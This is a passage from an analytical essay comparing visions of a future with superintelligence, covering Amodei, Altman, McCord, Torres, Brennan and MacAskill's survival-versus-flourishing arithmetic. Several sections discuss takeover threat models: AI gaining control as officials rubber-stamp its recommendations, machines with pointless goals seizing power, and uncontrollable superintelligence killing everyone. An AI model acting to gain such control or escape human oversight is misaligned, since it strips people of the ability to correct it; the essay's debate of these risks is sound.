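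Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of such tasks was "mixed", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought limits might be needed on AI that builds the next AI and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly. The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that he did not address his earlier remarks.

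Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He thinks they repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Both sides had commercial reasons to care. Some AI leaders feared that talk of a handover would feed the public backlash, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

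Part of the case against Amodei is weak. One of the remarks Mills quoted, about AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei presents this there as one of several possible economies, all of which he says could have many problems. He also says governments should not turn their economic policy over to AI. But he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" in developing countries that choose to adopt them, and most people would consider a finance minister's work to be governing.

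The line between governing and completing tasks is therefore less clear than he suggests. If a hospital's AI decides which patient gets the only available liver, it is completing a task and also applying a rule about who lives. An AI can also gain control through many small tasks if officials approve whatever it recommends because they can no longer check it. Anthropic faces this problem itself, since Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. A society could lose the ability to overrule its machines without voting to give it up, and if the loss were permanent, catastrophists would count it as an existential catastrophe. Guillaume Verdon of e/acc might welcome that loss, but Marc Andreessen could not do so without contradicting his promise that people will remain the masters of technology.

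### Altman's gentler version

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is much shorter and calmer than Amodei's writing. Altman says the takeoff has started but will feel manageable, because people adapt and wonders soon become routine. He expected AI to find new insights in 2026, which it has done, and thought robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. By 2035, he imagines, people may be starting to colonise space or connecting their brains to computers. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He spends one paragraph on what might go wrong in the first step, compared with Amodei's thousands of words. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not. Even a sympathetic pro-growth newsletter, Faster, Please!,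 advised treating the essay partly as persuasion, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Altman does worry that a single person, company or country could control too much of the technology, and he wants to prevent that.

### How far ahead they look

Amodei complained in January that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. His own vision is more detailed than most. He says which diseases would disappear, how fast poor countries' economies might grow and why he wants democracy to win. He compares the values behind his vision with those of the Culture, the rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's novels.

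But nearly all of it concerns the first ten years. Readers learn that people might live as long as they want, but they learn little about what such lives would be like, whether people would share the world with conscious machines, or who would own what the machines produce. Altman looks further ahead in only one passage, where he hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look fake to us and feel important to the people doing them.

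Amodei has good reasons to stop at ten years, since forecasts get worse with distance and he dislikes company leaders who talk like prophets. But by his own account, the present economy stops working at about the point where his description ends. He hopes that AI will by then help people design a new one. In November, he and his rivals were arguing about how much of that designing people would still do themselves.

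## The Cosmos Institute's charge that neither side has a positive vision

The Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* (2024) charges that both camps fail to describe a future worth wanting, a complaint Amodei made two years later. Brendan McCord, the American technology entrepreneur who wrote it, had founded two AI start-ups, which sold for $400 million, and had then spent three or four hours a night reading philosophy. He was setting up the institute so that other technologists would study philosophical questions too. Its founding fellows include the economist Tyler Cowen and Jack Clark, who helped to found Anthropic.

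McCord writes that neither "existential pessimism", his name for the catastrophists' outlook, nor accelerationism "presents a genuinely positive vision for humanity's future". This could mean that the two camps have no vision, that they have one but don't state it, or that they have a bad one. McCord shifts between the first and third meanings, which require different evidence.

### What each side lacks, according to McCord

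McCord divides the pessimists into three overlapping schools: effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists. Rationalists, who gathered around the blogs of Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, try to reason better, largely by putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them as they get new evidence. Longtermists think the distant future matters enormously because so many people might live in it. McCord complains that the three schools have made avoiding disaster the goal and would remake society to achieve it. He also thinks their fear of the extreme case makes them overlook more ordinary harms, such as loneliness, propaganda and the loss of office jobs.

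McCord also worries about what would happen if they succeeded. He says Bostrom both predicts and recommends a single world authority, which AI would make possible. McCord thinks people living under it might have everything they wanted but lose the ability to judge for themselves. For example, a benevolent system might choose everyone's job, diet and spouse, and choose well. Nobody would have died, and most people might say they were happy, but McCord would still count this as a failure because nobody would be running their own life.

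He is more sympathetic to the accelerationists and shares their gratitude for science and capitalism. But he accuses them of treating growth and technology as the only purposes of human life, and of reducing each person to "a link in an evolutionary chain". The criticism fits Verdon much better than Andreessen, who wants growth for people's sake.

McCord's best point applies to both men. If AI is a tool, as Andreessen says, somebody has to decide what to use it for, and they can't work that out from a theory of growth. If AI is the next stage of evolution, people have nothing left to decide. Andreessen would probably answer that each buyer decides individually. But a market can't settle questions that people have to answer together, such as whether to build machines that might replace them. McCord points out that classical liberals such as Locke and Montesquieu relied on individual rights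 and constitutional government, as well as trade, to guide progress.

Some accelerationists avoid the question by denying that there is a choice. Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, has argued that it makes no sense to choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, because the first kind will inevitably arrive. If this is right, there is little point in describing a better future, since nobody could choose it. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that people can influence which technologies come first, a view Vitalik Buterin shares.

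McCord mapped the money behind each school of thought to show that pessimism is the dominant philosophy of AI. He put the pessimists' total at $883 million over ten years, far more than any other school's, and later raised it to about $1.5 billion after learning of gifts he had missed. A 70 percent correction suggests the figures are rough. They must also exclude ordinary investment in AI companies, which was many times larger over the same decade. People who want AI to go faster can invest in the companies building it, so few of them need to fund a think tank. Still, the map supports the narrower claim that donors had paid for much more thinking about how AI might go wrong than about what it should be for.

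### Reason, decentralisation and autonomy

McCord set out his alternative in a follow-up for the Cosmos Institute in autumn 2024. It has three principles, each of which he links to a philosopher:

- **Reason**, from John Stuart Mill. People find the truth by hearing many opinions, so AI should encourage them to keep asking questions and not become an "autocomplete for life".
- **Decentralisation**, from Alexis de Tocqueville. A healthy society depends on groups that free people form for themselves, so AI should help them to organise without a central authority.
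- **Autonomy**, which he connects with Aristotle. A person needs freedom from outside control and also the self-mastery to use it, which people may lose if machines do their thinking.

An AI tutor that followed these principles might ask a student what she thought of an argument before giving its own view. The institute has funded a laboratory at Oxford to turn the philosophy into open-source software, and it gives fellowships and small grants to people who want to try similar projects.

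McCord is much less convincing about danger. He says a pause would be both impossible in an open society and unwise, and asks readers to imagine what would have been lost if people had paused before Darwin or Einstein. But nobody thought that publishing the theory of natural selection might kill everyone, and a limit on the largest training runs would not stop a scientist from publishing a theory. Einstein is also an odd example, because governments have spent decades restricting the bombs that modern physics made possible.

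In a later paper, *AI*, McCord again rejects both heavy regulation and unrestricted acceleration. He prefers gradual reforms that let people learn as they go, but a better account of human flourishing doesn't show that they could learn from a mistake with superintelligence.

### Replies from people who work on AI safety

Several readers thought McCord had described his opponents badly. One commenter on the Cosmos Institute's site wrote that the essay "deeply misrepresents AI safety", arguing that most of the field's founders were great optimists and that many were and are technological utopians. Another accused him of sometimes slipping into "enlightened centrism", the habit of finding both sides equally right and wrong whatever their arguments.

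After McCord posted the follow-up on LessWrong, a reader there wrote a longer reply. The reader said that McCord treated each side as a mood a person could adopt and never addressed the reasons for expecting AI to kill people. McCord had presented the case as a kind of Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. The reader said they had never met anyone working on the problem who put the risk below 1 percent, and that most put it between 5 and 99.5 percent.

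The reader is right. The calculations for people now alive show that the case for a short delay doesn't depend on infinity.

Catastrophists could also say that they don't owe anyone a vision, because a warning can be correct even if the people giving it have no idea what a good future would look like. This is a good defence of the warning but a weaker defence of the treaty that MIRI wants. MIRI is asking people to do without a technology that might cure their illnesses, possibly for several generations, and they may reasonably ask what future the wait is meant to lead to.

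### Is McCord's own answer too thin?

The philosopher R. J. Snell likes McCord's questions but does not think McCord can answer them. In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), he responds to McCord's statement that reason must act as an umpire between competing views. Snell says an umpire who understood only the physics of a moving ball would be useless, because umpires also have to know the purpose of the game and think it worth playing. Similarly, he argues, people can use logic to work out how to reach a goal or whether their beliefs contradict one another, but not to decide which goals are worth having.

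Snell says this requires a "thick" account of the good, with definite content about human nature and what a human life is for. He thinks the Enlightenment thinkers McCord admires discarded this content. He recommends the Aristotelian tradition, in which ethics helps people get from what they are to what they could become. He also doubts that reading the great books will be enough, because their authors disagree, and a reader with no tradition to start from may conclude that nothing is true.

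This is a fair criticism of McCord's first essay, in which he writes much more about inquiry than about what people might find through it. It is less fair to the follow-up, where McCord says that people need courage, self-mastery and the habit of deliberating, and that machines which make life easier can weaken all three. Someone who believed only in neutral procedures could not object to such a comfortable life. The Cosmos Institute's *Content Highlights* include later essays called *In Defense of Self-Direction* and *You Are Not a Function*, so the institute seems to have continued this line of thought.

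The more content McCord gives to autonomy, the more people will disagree with him. A nun who takes a vow of obedience gives up much of her self-direction for something she values more. McCord could reply that she chose it freely, but then he would again be praising choice and saying little about what is worth choosing. Snell admits he has the same difficulty. He thinks the Aristotelian tradition is true but accepts that many people will find it false or outdated.

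Neither McCord nor Snell describes an ordinary day in a world with superintelligence, though the people they criticise have said much more about it.

### Yudkowsky's hopes

McCord partly concedes the point. He says rationalists tend towards a transhumanist vision in which people escape the natural limits of suffering and death, and that Yudkowsky captures it well in his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. *Varieties of Doom* quotes a passage from it in which humanity's descendants have spread from star to star and don't tell their children that death once existed until they are old enough to bear it.

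Yudkowsky has expressed similar hopes outside fiction. The science writer Adam Becker opens his book *More Everything Forever* with them, and the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, quotes some of the details. Yudkowsky looks forward to perfect health and immortality, and says that anyone who imagines something "worse than mansions with robotic servants for everyone" is not being ambitious enough.

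In essays on what he called fun theory, written in 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky also asked whether people who lived for ever would run out of things worth doing. He argued that a good future would need real challenges, and that people should meet them by their own efforts instead of letting a superintelligence run their lives. He criticised the Culture, the fictional society whose values Amodei admires, because its machines overshadow its people. Whatever its faults, Yudkowsky's vision is a positive one, and its emphasis on people's own efforts is close to McCord's ideal of autonomy.

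Yudkowsky's positive vision also includes much stranger things than mansions. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, collects examples in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In one conversation, Yudkowsky described the happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun" in a network of computers powered by the Sun. He also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones. In another conversation, he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed themselves, but he added that people do not face this choice.

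Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding these beliefs from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book says humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, but MIRI wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres also argues that the two men count posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so our species could disappear without their calling it extinction.

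Torres has a point about the book. Steve Bannon, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, is unlikely to want a future of beings of light, and people who join a campaign deserve to know what its leaders hope will follow. But the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on those hopes. "Hiding" is also too strong for views that Yudkowsky repeats in public interviews and that his institute has published, if only in a footnote.

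Torres goes further and says that this plan would eliminate ordinary people. The main evidence is a remark by Yudkowsky about clearing everyone off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Yudkowsky could just as easily have meant that people would move elsewhere. In the same conversation, he said he saw the case for letting a living person accept eternal youth and refuse the upgrades. Still, if people came to think it wrong to have ordinary children, our species would dwindle to those already alive, which many people would call a slow extinction even if nobody had been killed.

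### One cosmic vision or several?

Torres's wider complaint is almost the opposite of McCord's. Torres thinks that both camps have basically the same vision and that it is dangerous. In 2023 Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of beliefs: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope, in different ways, that technology will take people beyond human limits, often through superhuman machines and settling space. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the pair's paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper traces the beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics.

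Torres applied the idea to accelerationists in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, effective accelerationists and longtermists would be about an inch apart, and people who study the harms AI already does would be three feet from both.

Both groups want civilisation to spread through space and use vastly more energy. They refer to the Kardashev scale, on which a type 1 civilisation uses all the energy of its planet, type 2 that of its star and type 3 that of its galaxy. Verdon wants humanity to climb the scale. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, has suggested adding a fourth type for the whole universe. A type 4 civilisation would have more than 10³³ times as much power as people use today.

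Torres does think the two groups want to maximise different things. Verdon wants to maximise the use of energy, while longtermists want to maximise something like the total amount of worthwhile experience. But Verdon also says that losing all consciousness would be the worst possible outcome, so even this difference is smaller than it looks. Some catastrophists accept the resemblance. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was a kind of e/acc for everything except things like nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the usual term was "doomer".

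Torres still called the quarrel a family dispute in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). Torres also described TESCREAL as a secular religion that can include a "clash of eschatologies", or rival beliefs about how the world will end.

The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both assume citizens should choose their leaders and may criticise them. But people who share premises can still reach different conclusions. Some effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

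Brennan also contradicts McCord's charge, saying that the people Torres attacks usually have "a very concrete vision of the future they want", including immortality, new kinds of minds and even the ability to fly. Brennan finds Torres's own vision much vaguer. Torres has called for humility, lower birth rates and closeness to nature, and at one point for slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care, and points out that for most of history only half of children reached 15, compared with 96 percent now. In Brennan's view, the two sides disagree about what utopia should look like.

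That is mostly right, although Torres has since been more specific. In the 2025 article on Yudkowsky's book, Torres suggested redirecting AI spending to restoring ecosystems, ending poverty and giving everyone free health care. Many voters would find this more attractive than life inside a computer. Achieving it would probably require a good deal of the growth and new technology that Torres has opposed.

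The map is misleading about policy too. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone. On the decision governments face now, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Verdon is.

Becker also considers the shared vision implausible and morally fraught, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. A reviewer of his book in the magazine Worth wonders why AI's prophets seem unable to imagine a future that is "neither utopian rapture nor total annihilation". Amodei's ten-year forecast is a partial exception. Becker is right that physics rules out endless growth, but a civilisation could grow for a very long time before it reached physical limits. His moral objection is stronger, because a future can be possible and still be one that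 most people would refuse.

### How the visions shrank

*Positive visions for AI*, a 2024 essay by Rudolf and Florence, offers a third diagnosis, which is that people who wrote about AI once had enormous hopes that shrank as the technology came closer. The mathematician I. J. Good expected AI to be the last invention humanity would need to make. On SL4, an early mailing list, Yudkowsky and others discussed colonising the universe.

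Rudolf and Florence give three reasons for the change among people who work on AI safety. Those who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it. Those who work on policy avoid talk that sounds like science fiction, because they don't want to look weird. And as AI improved, researchers turned from grand ideas to practical experiments on real systems. The companies changed for a different reason. DeepMind set out to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but it became part of a large corporation. OpenAI grew more concerned with products and profit.

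The accelerationists inherited the optimism, but their visions, Rudolf and Florence say, seem to go no further than billion-dollar start-ups. This is unfair to Verdon, who writes about consciousness reaching the stars, though it may well be true of many people who put "e/acc" after their names.

The explanation for the safety researchers is more persuasive. The first reason is sensible, since people who think they may soon die have more urgent things to do than describe a good future. The second leads to what Torres complains about, a movement whose members keep their larger hopes out of the documents politicians read.

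The early days were less thoughtful than this history suggests. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list barred debate about whether a future was desirable, so its members could hold huge hopes without defending them. The trend has also partly reversed. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* a few months after *Positive visions for AI*, and Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* the following year.

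Rudolf and Florence try to supply the positive vision they think both sides lack. In the near future, they expect AI to take over paperwork, give everyone a good tutor and make agreements much cheaper to negotiate. Later, machines might produce so much that nobody has to work, and people could spend their time on friendship, art and sport. They argue this can be a good life because some people have already lived something like it, including the Victorian upper class, rich start-up founders in San Francisco and visitors to Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert.

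These examples show that people can enjoy life without needing a wage, but the Victorians had servants and the festival ends after a week. They also largely leave open who would own the machines. Rudolf and Florence recognise this problem, noting that industrial countries became powerful by having large, educated and prosperous populations, and that governments might have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed.

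One commenter found even this essay too timid. They thought a good outcome would probably involve people uploading their minds and living in simulations, and hoped to visit ancient Greece and learn magic at Hogwarts. One of the essay's authors replied that a future centred on entertainment would not move them, and admitted that they had avoided listing concrete outcomes partly because it was hard. The exchange suggests another reason why visions of the future become less ambitious, which is that detailed ones tend to sound childish to anyone who doesn't share the writer's tastes, while general ones can sound empty.

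### No vision, an unstated one or the wrong one?

McCord's charge is false if he means that nobody in either camp has imagined a good future, but it is much closer to the truth as a description of what they tell the public. Yudkowsky's hopes appear mainly in old essays, fan fiction and interviews, and he says little about them in the book in which he asks governments to act. Verdon is open about machines succeeding humanity, but the accelerationists with political influence talk mostly about state laws and China.

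Whether these are the wrong visions depends on what people value, and evidence about who said what can't settle that. But a small group of people with unusual tastes worked them out. Brennan, who defends them, agrees that the discussion needs more people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

Leaving the vision unstated is a bigger problem for the accelerationists. A transhumanist and a bishop can both support a halt to superintelligence without agreeing about the future until somebody proposes to lift it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would require strong public support for lifting the halt, so people would have to debate the future then. Accelerationists are asking people to accept a risk now in return for what AI will bring. Someone who would take that risk for Andreessen's future, in which people own the machines, might well refuse it for Verdon's.

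## William MacAskill's case for aiming beyond survival

William MacAskill agrees with the Cosmos Institute that hardly anyone has described a good future with superintelligence, and he has tried to work out how much this matters. He now works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world could get through the arrival of superintelligence. In August 2025 it published his series "Better Futures", six essays, two of them written with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid extinction and still miss out on most of what it could have achieved, and that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring that humanity survives.

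### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill splits the value of the future into two numbers. Surviving, or S, is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by machines with pointless goals. Flourishing, or F, is how good the future will be on average if people do get through. He measures it on a scale from 0, for extinction, to 1, for a future in which things go about as well as they possibly could. The expected value of the future is then

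expected value = S × F

In his example, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 100 percent while leaving S unchanged would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 percent to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

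In general, perfect safety adds (1 − S) × F and a perfect future adds S × (1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first reproduces MacAskill's other figures. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) gives ratios from 1.9, when S is 65 percent and F is 50 percent, to 9,801, when S is 99 percent and F is 1 percent. The ratio depends heavily on F, as the table shows.

| F | Gain from certain survival, if S is 80% | Gain from a perfect future, if S is 80% | Ratio | Ratio if S is only 10% |
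|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The last column is for readers who agree with MIRI that extinction is about 90 percent likely. Even if they accept MacAskill's 10 percent for F, they should think the two problems equally large. If they instead expect survivors to build a future half as good as the best, survival is nine times the larger problem.

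The 10 percent is MacAskill's judgment, and he has changed it several times. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* says that he put F below 1 percent in his book *What We Owe the Future*, later raised it to nearly 10 percent, and then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent. With S at 80 percent, those revisions took the ratio from more than 396 to about 36, and then to between 36 and 76. The exact figure of 36 therefore deserves little weight. The more modest claim, that there is more to gain from improving whichever of S and F is further from 100 percent, doesn't depend on it.

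A perfect future is also out of reach, so MacAskill considers small improvements too. In his example, adding one percentage point to F does eight times as much good as adding one to S. He guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Since he thinks flourishing is a problem about 100 times as large, his figures taken literally would make work on it about 100 times as valuable. He claims only that its value is at least "in the same ballpark", which suggests that he doesn't fully trust the multiplication.

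### A narrow target

MacAskill's low figure for F rests on the claim that most futures that look good are much worse than the best. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), he and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it. They are all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. He and Moorhouse think this future, which most people would call a triumph, could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed.

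They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and that often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong. The present may be no better. Environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion each believe that a different moral catastrophe is happening now.

Advanced AI would create new ways for the future to go wrong. If software minds can have good or bad lives, and people own them as they own software today, most of the minds in existence might have far worse lives than they could have had. If every such mind got a vote instead, minds that can copy themselves would soon outvote everyone else. There is often no safe choice, because the cautious option under one moral theory is a disaster under another.

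Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future comes from multiplying its ingredients rather than adding them. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each with a score between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the value falls to 0.07. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression.

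If all the scores are random and independent, the average future with five ingredients is worth about 7 percent as much as one better than 99.9 percent of futures. That is close to MacAskill's own estimate of F, but the model gives 26 percent with two ingredients and 2 percent with ten, and nobody knows how many ingredients there are. The average would also be higher if societies that got one thing right tended to get the others right too. So the model shows only how F could be low.

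People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted them. Forethought doubts that future people will aim at the best future in the same way, even with superintelligent advisers. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles, and further moral reflection might likewise move people's views further apart. Many people may also not want to do what a wiser version of themselves would recommend.

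Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a few want to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both groups can have nearly everything they want. But groups might also threaten to do things others find horrifying, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value.

### Does value have that shape?

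Someone could reject MacAskill's scale, on which a future is worth less than half of the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be preferable to having it for certain. If common-sense utopia were worth less than half, people should give it up for a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. Most people would surely refuse the gamble, and if they are right to, common-sense utopia is worth more than 60 percent of the best future. F could then be quite high, provided that survival is likely to lead to such a utopia.

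Forethought replies that it is surprisingly hard to construct a theory of value on which a very good future is easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the value it could. If value has a ceiling and the theory counts good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of suffering in a very large civilisation can spoil the whole future. Theories that avoid both results have other strange implications. In one, adding a single happy solar system to a vast universe could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

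This shows that no simple formula fits people's judgments, but people don't have to accept a formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that under some reasonable moral views, futures can't be given numerical values. In one illustration, they divide their confidence equally among three simple theories, and common-sense utopia is worth 53 percent as much as the best future. Other ways of averaging give very different results.

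A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as hollow, since even our own world without its pain might score very low. This makes MacAskill's view less gloomy, and it makes it easier to understand why someone might settle for less than the best.

### Can anyone steer the distant future?

Matthew Barnett objects to *Astronomical Waste* on the grounds that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and this objection applies to MacAskill too. MacAskill replies that AI could make some decisions permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that the country or company that controls superintelligence might become something like a world government. Advanced AI could also enforce laws indefinitely. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy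 as reaches the Earth, so a state with a temporary lead might make it permanent by claiming resources in space.

If this is right, people can influence the distant future without foreseeing what anyone will do then. They only need to judge, for example, that a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a society able to correct its mistakes. The reply is convincing for a few such decisions. For most others, including what rights to give software minds, it is much harder to tell which choice would be better. MacAskill warns that many of his own proposals may be misguided or even harmful.

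A more practical difficulty is that there may be too little time. MacAskill says that work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because new fields of research take years to produce anything useful. Daniel Kokotajlo's group now thinks AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027. If so, much of this work would come too late. MacAskill answers that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that people can begin with small versions of the big problems. For instance, rules about who may mine asteroids could set precedents for who may claim stars.

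### Should survival come first?

Catastrophists can object that preventing extinction must come first, because people have to survive in order to flourish. MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to abandon that work, and says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour it. But he doesn't think that preventing extinction and working towards a flourishing future can wait for each other. Decisions about who controls superintelligence and what values it has may come in the same few years as the danger of extinction, and they could be just as hard to reverse.

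Measures that protect survival can also make the future worse. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill said many people who worry about existential risk favour an intense concentration of power, because a single authority could stop everyone else from building something dangerous. He thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and would be unlikely to improve them without equals to argue with.

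MacAskill also makes a more unusual argument, that the worlds people manage to rescue will tend to be bad ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and F at 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and F at 1 percent. On average, the risk is 20 percent and F is 10 percent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth, on average, only 1.9 percent of the best. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assuming that danger and bad government are this closely linked. MIRI thinks alignment is technically hard, and if so, a well-run world could fail at it too.

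A further objection is political. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says people agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. The mixed list of signatories to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence supports this.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that humanity aim for what he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do in life but can still see that a good education will help.

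MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim directly for it, but since Plato's *Republic* their designs have usually horrified later generations. "Protopians", a term from futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this works badly when many huge problems arise at once and their solutions conflict. For example, it gives no good way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

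MacAskill bases his account of what viatopia would contain on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. One version is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe, then take as long as it needed to debate what a good future is.

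Much of this resembles Brendan McCord's third way, but the Cosmos Institute distrusts MacAskill's whole style of thinking. The institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* attacks his later theory of saturationism, in which each extra life adds less value the more it resembles existing lives. The institute applies Hayek's argument about prices to values, objecting that no theorist can work out the best future because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results.

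This criticism mostly doesn't apply to viatopia, because MacAskill also says that people have almost no idea what the best future would be. He told Wiblin that he is "very pro distribution of power". He compared viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make decisions and left them free to experiment. The criticism applies more strongly to the formula, because anyone who puts a number on F assumes that somebody can rank futures from the outside.

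The danger of planners also applies to a long reflection, because someone has to decide which choices can wait, who takes part in the debate and when it ends. Making the world safe enough for a long reflection might require permanent decisions about world government and AI, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Wiblin raised a similar problem with Forethought's design for an international project to build superintelligence, which some readers found dystopian. MacAskill admitted "a huge tension" but defended the idea as safer than a project run by the United States alone, because several democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian.

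### Other visions

Nick Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* begins about where MacAskill stops. Bostrom assumes that AI has arrived safely, society is well governed and technology can do nearly anything physics allows. He asks what people would then live for. Besides losing their jobs, they might face the larger problem of losing the reason for much of what they do outside work. Exercise seems pointless if a pill keeps everyone fit, and so does looking after a child if a robot does it better.

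Bostrom finds several partial answers. Pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake need no further purpose. People can also set themselves goals, as they do in games, or take part in traditions that require them to do something in person. He writes a lot about what an individual life could contain and little about how to reach such a world, which is almost the reverse of the emphasis in viatopia.

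*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts other proposals into five overlapping groups. The table compares them with Bostrom's.

| Proposal | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through abundance | Great wealth and cheap bargaining make cooperation pay better than conflict | How to prevent a scramble for power before the wealth arrives |
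| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow their own values, and anyone may leave | Who protects the right to leave against a much stronger power |
| Waypoints, including viatopia | The conditions for making good choices later | The final choice, and who decides when to make it |
| Bargains with AI | Humans keep a limited share of the universe, and AI takes the rest | Why a superintelligence would offer a deal or keep to it |
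| Extrapolated preferences | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer | Whose wishes count, and how anyone could check the answer |
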